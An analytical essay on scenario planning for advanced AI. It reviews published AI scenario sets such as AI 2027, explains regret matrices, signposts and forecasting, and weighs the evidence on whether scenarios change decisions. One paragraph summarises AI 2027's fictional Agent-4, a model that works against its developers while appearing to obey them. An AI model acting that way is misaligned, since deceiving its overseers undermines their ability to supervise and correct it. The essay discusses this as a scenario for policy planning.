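*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers, written at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The team also used morphological analysis. They began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer leads by a year or more. They then filtered the combinations of answers, grouped those that remained into about ten stories, and revised the stories with the help of 20 experts from outside the industry. The report cites Shell's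 2025 energy scenarios as one inspiration, for their mix of modelling and narrative.

The team published some of its filter's rules. One excludes an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, on the assumption that governments wouldn't otherwise give AI such priority. I doubt this, because governments can race towards a technology they only expect, as the United States did when it began the Manhattan Project before anyone had a bomb.

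The team also left out a scenario in which powerful open-weight models aren't misused on a large scale. It did so because misuse matters more to policy, not because it found that outcome unlikely. This is a fair way to keep the set small, but a European government counting on powerful open models to reduce its dependence on American companies won't find its official future among the scenarios.

In Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the public version, the team writes that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". That seems like a mistake even if it is true, because the people who expect business as usual are the ones who most need to see what it would take. (One ending, "A bright winter", comes close: by 2029 AI is just another tool.)

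Each scenario opens with its assumptions, which is the best feature of the set. In Plateau, more computing power stops producing much better models, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest. Those assumptions contradict three links in the loop that OpenAI's finance chief published, so OpenAI's managers could use Plateau almost as it stands.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a single detailed story with two endings. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within months. Each model is harder to supervise than the last, until one called Agent-4 works against its makers while appearing to obey them. The developers slow down in one ending and race on in the other.

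AI 2027 started from the predictions of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all expected AGI within five years, and described what that might look like. It challenged the "glorious future" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected at the end of the labs' timetable, but not the timetable itself. The timetable was the challenge for most governments, which had no plans for superintelligence this decade.

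Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy, and this led to misunderstanding. Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase, the date by which he gave it even odds, had already slipped to 2028 before publication. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still the single most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Many people then read the title as a confident forecast. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected press reports, pointing out that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

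FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the project's timeline forecast, was also one of its critics. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted. Six months after publication, FutureSearch (2025) restated the case for slower progress, quoting the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on what was holding coding agents back: "Actually making it work." Automated programming is a good part of the story to challenge because it comes first, and a delay there delays everything after it.

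The authors have replied mainly by comparing their forecasts with events. Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their timelines had shortened slightly again. They put the real pace of progress at 70–90% of the story's, which is much closer to their view than to a threefold delay.

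They count the automation of coding in early 2026 as a success. Their misses include the merger of China's AI projects, which happens in the story but had not happened by mid-2026. The latest forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so a ministry considering a slowdown shouldn't take them as a forecast of its own future.

As a scenario set, *AI 2027* obviously lacks a slow-progress scenario, since progress is fast in both endings. It also does poorly on the conjunction test, because the full story needs many things to happen in order. But a government can prepare for automated AI research without believing in Agent-4. If each step had an 80% chance, a figure invented for illustration, the first two together would have a 64% chance, regardless of how likely the later steps are.

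### Scenarios made by someone else

Van der Heijden would have doubted that public scenarios like these could do much good. He thought one organisation's scenarios would suit another only by coincidence, and that stories that are extremely helpful to their makers usually mean little to anyone else. Managers are puzzled by different things and have different strategies to test.

One decent reply is that few organisations can assemble 70 experts, so a public set at least spares them the research. Another is that users can adapt it. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care reworked the government's scenarios for hospitals and care homes, then revised them after interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. It kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI because it saw the question for health care as how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That makes sense for testing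 whether the health system is ready, but it means that nobody in the exercise has to consider a hospital that has reorganised itself around AI that arrives late.

I think van der Heijden was right about scenarios that people use straight off the shelf, and too pessimistic about them as raw material. An organisation that has written down its official future can look for a published story in which each assumption fails:

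| Assumption | Scenario in which it fails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs keep producing much better models | Plateau | Centre for Future Generations |
| Investors keep covering what revenue does not | Slow Burn, with a market correction in 2028 | Government Office for Science |
| Developers can control who gets dangerous abilities | "Decentralised mayhem", an ending of Plateau | Centre for Future Generations |
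| AI complements workers rather than replacing them | Transformation Economy | Government Office for Science |
| Abilities do not jump suddenly | The race to superintelligence | *AI 2027* |
| Organisations adopt AI once it is good enough | None in the UK set | |

Where the search comes up empty, as in the last row, the organisation has to write the scenario itself.

### When the challenger becomes the default

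A persuasive scenario can become the next official future. The Government Office for Science wants departments to treat its set of scenarios as a "shared baseline", for consistency. That is a reasonable aim, since two ministries can hardly coordinate if one is planning for mass unemployment and the other for a shortage of workers, but shared expectations can also lead to groupthink.

Five scenarios without likelihoods are harder to turn into a default than one forecast, because no department can point to an approved favourite. But in all five, AI in 2030 is well ahead of AI in 2026. A department that has tested its policy against them will feel thorough without having considered a world in which AI has advanced little by 2030.

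The shift is easier to see in *AI 2027*, which now expresses real progress as a percentage of the story's pace. It also checks whether events are going in a different direction, but people will remember the percentage, which assumes that the world is following the story and measures only how fast.

The office's best defence is that it replaced its own scenarios. Even so, the 2023 scenarios weren't public until April 2025, so they were old when most readers first saw them. A set of AI scenarios should include an expiry date, counted from when its makers gathered the evidence, and a list of everything its stories have in common. Whoever writes the next set can start with a story that departs from something on that list.

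## How to test a strategy, and how to tell whether the exercise worked

Many scenario workshops leave managers knowing more about the outside world but no clearer about what to do. Van der Heijden writes that these workshops end with an unanswered "So what?", and that this has turned many people off the method. His remedy, wind tunnelling, is to test every strategy against every scenario and redesign the weak ones.

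The name comes from aircraft design. Engineers can't fully calculate how a new aircraft will behave, so they test a model in a wind tunnel under take-off, cruising, crosswind and landing conditions. Then they change the design and test it again. They don't ask which condition is most likely, because the aircraft has to cope with all of them.

Shell tried a rough version of this test after the 1972 presentation. According to Wack, it asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their current strategies against two scenarios in which the oil supply broke down. They used the scenario in which everyone muddles through as a check.

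### The matrix and regret

Van der Heijden lays out the results in a scenario-strategy matrix, with a row for each strategy and a column for each scenario. His example is a multinational in South Africa in the early 1990s that was under pressure to leave. Its options were to withdraw, carry on as before, make only short-term investments, or invest for the long term. The scenarios were four stories about the country's political future, ranging from a government that still didn't represent most South Africans to a long, gradual improvement. Managers read across each row, and a strategy whose results vary a lot between scenarios is risky.

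A manager preparing for a shock will also want to know what the preparation costs if the shock comes late. Wack used "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure this. Shell typically needed five years to bring a new facility into service and 15 to pay it off. Suppose Shell cancelled a refinery. If the disruption came five years late, the refinery would have opened just in time for the slump, so cancelling it would still look wise. If the disruption came 15 years late, the refinery would have paid for itself by then, and Shell would have given up years of good business.

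In a matrix that scores each strategy in each scenario, a strategy's "regret" in a given scenario, to use Wack's term, is the best score any strategy gets there minus its own. An AI lab that needs two years to open a data centre and six years to write off the chips could test delays of two and six years.

### A worked example

Suppose a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities must choose one of three plans. It can spend its whole budget on testing closed models before release (all-in), divide the budget between that testing and defence against misuse of open models (split), or spend 40% now and hold the rest until signposts appear (reserve). In its official future, dangerous abilities will appear first in closed models, and developers will submit those models for testing.

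The body's staff score each plan out of 10 in four scenarios. All the numbers are invented, and regret is in brackets.

| Plan | Official future | Fast progress kept inside labs | Open models catch up | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all-in | 9 (0) | 4 (3) | 1 (6) | 6 (2) | 6 |
| B: split | 7 (2) | 5 (2) | 7 (0) | 4 (4) | 4 |
| C: reserve | 6 (3) | 7 (0) | 6 (1) | 8 (0) | 3 |

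The all-in plan is excellent if the official future arrives. It does badly if labs keep their strongest models for internal use, because those models never go through a pre-release test, and it fails almost completely if anyone can download a dangerous model. The reserve plan is never terrible, and its largest regret is smaller than that of either other plan.

Someone who is confident in the official future may still prefer all-in. Let *p* be the probability of the official future, and suppose the other three scenarios are equally likely. The expected scores are then

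all-in: 9*p* + (11/3)(1 − *p*)

reserve: 6*p* + 7(1 − *p*)

and they are equal at *p* = 10/19, or about 53%. Above that, all-in has the highest expected score of the three plans, and below it the reserve plan does. The split plan never comes first on these assumptions, but it would if the only possibilities were the official future and open models catching up, at even odds. It would then score 7, against 6 for the reserve plan and 5 for all-in.

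Adding a plan nobody wants can change how the other plans rank by regret. Suppose someone proposes spending everything on defence against open models, with scores of 2, 3, 10 and 3. This is a poor plan, with a largest regret of 7. But it raises the best score in the third column from 7 to 10, which raises the reserve plan's largest regret from 3 to 4 and ties that plan with the split plan. Planners should therefore agree on the list of serious options before they calculate regret.

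Van der Heijden wouldn't choose a strategy yet anyway. In his experience, most management teams keep changing each strategy until the choice becomes clear, rather than weighting the criteria and adding up a total. He borrows four types of strategy from the marketing expert Steven Schnaars. A robust strategy does reasonably well in every scenario, a flexible one keeps options open, multiple coverage pursues several strategies at once, and a gamble does very well in some scenarios but poorly in others. All-in is a gamble, and van der Heijden would consider a gamble only if the organisation could survive the worst case.

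The reserve plan leaves too many closed models untested in the official future. To address this weakness, the testing body could spend 60% now instead of 40%, and hire people who can work on both closed and open models. Suppose the new plan scores 8, 6, 6 and 7. Its regret is then 1 in every scenario, and the all-in plan beats it only if the official future is more than about 73% likely. People tend to be generous when they score a plan they have just improved, so somebody else should do the scoring.

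### Can anyone put a probability on a scenario?

Lawfare recounts that in 1973 Henry Kissinger described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future" and wished someone would give him the odds. Van der Heijden thinks nobody can, because strategy deals with unique events. A probability makes sense for dice or the weather, where people know the rules or have long records. Experts who estimate the probability of a unique event are reasoning by analogy, and he calls the results "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless".

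In his two examples of such reasoning, managers expected the internet to reach everyone because the telephone had, and expected Europe to adopt a common currency because it already had a common market. He was writing in 1997, and both predictions turned out broadly right. This suggests that analogies can contain information, though two correct guesses don't vindicate the method.

The forecasters' main reply is that you can test someone's accuracy over hundreds of forecasts, even if a single probability is untestable. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament that American intelligence ran from 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking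 accuracy this way can identify people who do much better than the baseline.

This reply is only partly convincing for AI. Sarma and colleagues concede that nobody can build a track record on the arrival of AGI, only on intermediate questions. They describe an experiment, covering 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. Both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other subjects, underestimated progress. The superforecasters were furthest off, so a good record in geopolitics apparently doesn't carry over to AI.

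Forecasters also argue that every choice implies a probability. If the testing body accepts the scores and cares about the average, picking all-in over the reserve plan means acting as though the official future were at least 53% likely. That is only a range, but this seems like the best use of probabilities in a scenario exercise, because managers who would never agree on whether the figure is 60% or 70% can often agree on whether it is above 53%. Redesigning the plan also moved the threshold by 20 points, which could easily matter more than a better forecast.

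*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes the disagreement as one between plausibility and probability. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) had already proposed combining the two approaches for American national security. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, researchers at RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, have since worked out a procedure. They break each scenario down into its driving forces and then into observable signals, which they turn into questions with definite answers for forecasters. When an answer is surprising, the planners go back to the scenarios.

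### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. "By 30 June, an open-weight model will match the best closed model's January score on this hacking test" would qualify, because forecasters can put a probability on it and everyone will know on 1 July whether it happened. "Open models are getting better" is too vague to be a signpost.

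Suppose the testing body gives the official future a probability of 55% and each of the other three scenarios 15%, which puts the all-in plan narrowly ahead of the other two original plans. Then the open-weight model passes. The staff had judged this result three times as likely in the scenario where open models are catching up as in any other. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that scenario rises from 15% to 35%, and that of the official future falls to 42%. All-in now ranks last of the three plans, with an expected score of 5.3, against 6.4 for the split plan and 6.3 for the reserve plan.

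This is also a way to choose signposts. If the same plan would rank first whatever the result, the signpost isn't worth much attention, however interesting it is. Agachi and her co-authors similarly filter their questions by how valuable the answers would be to decision-makers.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to set explicit triggers for reassessment. They suggest that governments should rethink any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems become able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Outsiders could test for the software trigger, but only the labs have the data for the research trigger, so a ministry can't use that one unless the labs report the data.

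They are much more cautious about "trip wires", which would set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on the context. The same history could also support using trip wires, since policy may have changed little because nobody had committed to changing it.

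A decent compromise is to commit to a meeting and a default. If the open-weight model passes, a named official has to convene the budget holders within two weeks, and the reserve goes to open-model defence unless they agree on something else. This fits van der Heijden's conditions for a flexible strategy, which are that the decision-maker knows how the plan will change in each scenario, watches for signs of which one is arriving, and responds quickly. Unless those conditions are met, holding back part of the budget doesn't make the strategy flexible.

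Different policies need different kinds of signposts. Sarma and colleagues would trigger security measures when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before its release. Help for displaced workers can begin after jobs have been lost, but a government needs years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so it has to start building them well before the losses occur.

Signposts also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to show further progress. Whoever keeps the list of signposts should replace a benchmark before it saturates.

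Scenarios also go out of date, and few organisations can repeat a workshop whenever conditions change. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, try to solve this with software that generates every story that could unfold within a set number of events. Starting from relations among six countries in January 2021, the software generated stories with wars between five pairs of countries, three of which had broken out by January 2026. The researchers built the model after the events, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been.

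### Does it change decisions?

Van der Heijden admits that Shell could rarely trace better performance to its scenarios, which is typical of the field. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) finds that most of the literature describes how to do scenario planning and asserts, with little robust evidence, that it works. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) reviewed the research and found it relevant to practice but low in rigour. Many of the accounts were by practitioners who had an interest in the result.

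A 2001 study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable. This doesn't show that scenarios caused the difference, because strong companies may have more time and money for them.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, asked the narrower question of whether scenarios change what experts recommend. They ran one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. A few days beforehand, the participants, mostly transport executives and government planners, recommended for or against investments such as highways and rail lines over a 30-year horizon. Those at the state department and the port also rated how sure they were. At the workshop, participants spent the morning working within a single scenario and the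 afternoon comparing all of them.

At the port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgments (69%) in some way between the first questionnaire and the last, but their average confidence barely changed, going from 81.1% to 81.4%.

Most of the changes after the morning session matched what the group had concluded from its scenario. Of the changed judgments, 63% became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 69% became less favourable when the group had found it wasteful. That is encouraging if managers see several scenarios, but worrying if they spend most of their time on one. Experts were also least likely to change the judgments they had been most certain of. About 36% of these changed, compared with 71% of all judgments at the port. An official future consists largely of things people are certain of, so it is probably the hardest thing for a single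 workshop to change.

The federal agency's workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. At the start, 65% of recommendations were to commit to specific projects, the least flexible option. By the end, that share had fallen to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options had risen from 12% to 23%.

This is decent evidence that scenarios can shift experts towards flexibility, but Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers just because they were asked the same questions again. The statistical test also treated the 351 pairs of recommendations as independent, though they came from only 27 people, which makes the result look firmer than it is. The participants weren't accountable for their advice, and nobody followed up to see what the agencies built.

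In earlier experiments, MBA students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, but psychology students became more sure than a control group. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that experts who worked through detailed scenarios raised their estimates for so many outcomes that the probabilities added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts were the most affected. Vivid detail makes each scenario seem more likely, and people forget to lower their estimates for the others. If managers give four mutually exclusive scenarios probabilities of 50%, 35%, 30% and 25%, the total is 140%, and the planners should ask them to correct their estimates before anyone calculates an expected score.

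*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* includes an example about AI agents but no test of whether the procedure changes decisions. A lab or ministry could run such a test by having its managers divide 100 points among the projects competing for next year's budget, much as Phadnis's experts used poker chips to divide points among investments. A random half of the teams would attend the workshop in spring and the rest in autumn. Just before the autumn workshop, everyone would divide the points again. If both halves had changed their allocations by the same amount, outside news would be a likelier explanation than the workshop. The test would miss some of the workshop's effect because colleagues from the two halves would talk to each other, and van der Heijden would say that prompting such conversations is the workshop's purpose.

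### Signs that it failed

The clearest sign that the exercise failed is that no plan changed. A single exercise can legitimately confirm a strategy, but the managers should then be able to name the scenario in which it came closest to failing and say what they would have done instead. If they remember only that the day was stimulating, they are like the two thirds of Shell's decision centres that enjoyed the 1972 scenarios and carried on as before. An evaluator can compare the budgets from before and after the exercise and ask about every large item that stayed the same.

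Scenario exercises sometimes fail because of the organisation rather than the stories. After reviewing 52 studies, the European Environment Agency warns that even well-made scenarios can fail if they are irrelevant, lack support from key people, or have no proper place in the organisation. Shell gave its scenarios such a place through its rule about testing new proposals against the current ones. Fitzsimmons, who studied scenario planning at the Pentagon, blames both features of the department's bureaucracy and the uncertainty it faces.

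Another bad sign is that managers have picked a favourite. They may still talk about four scenarios, but their spreadsheet uses one set of demand assumptions, and the other three scenarios are in an appendix. Van der Heijden warns planners against preferring a scenario for this reason. Assigning probabilities doesn't have to cause this problem, since a manager can think the official future is 60% likely and still prepare for the other 40%. The problem starts when managers adopt the 60% scenario as their base case and, a year later, have forgotten the alternatives.

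Signposts are the easiest part to neglect, because the workshop is over by the time they matter. Better forecasts alone won't help. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two forecasting efforts, one run by American intelligence, whose results policymakers "essentially ignored". Anyone judging an exercise six months later should ask who last checked the signposts, when, and which budget that person can change.
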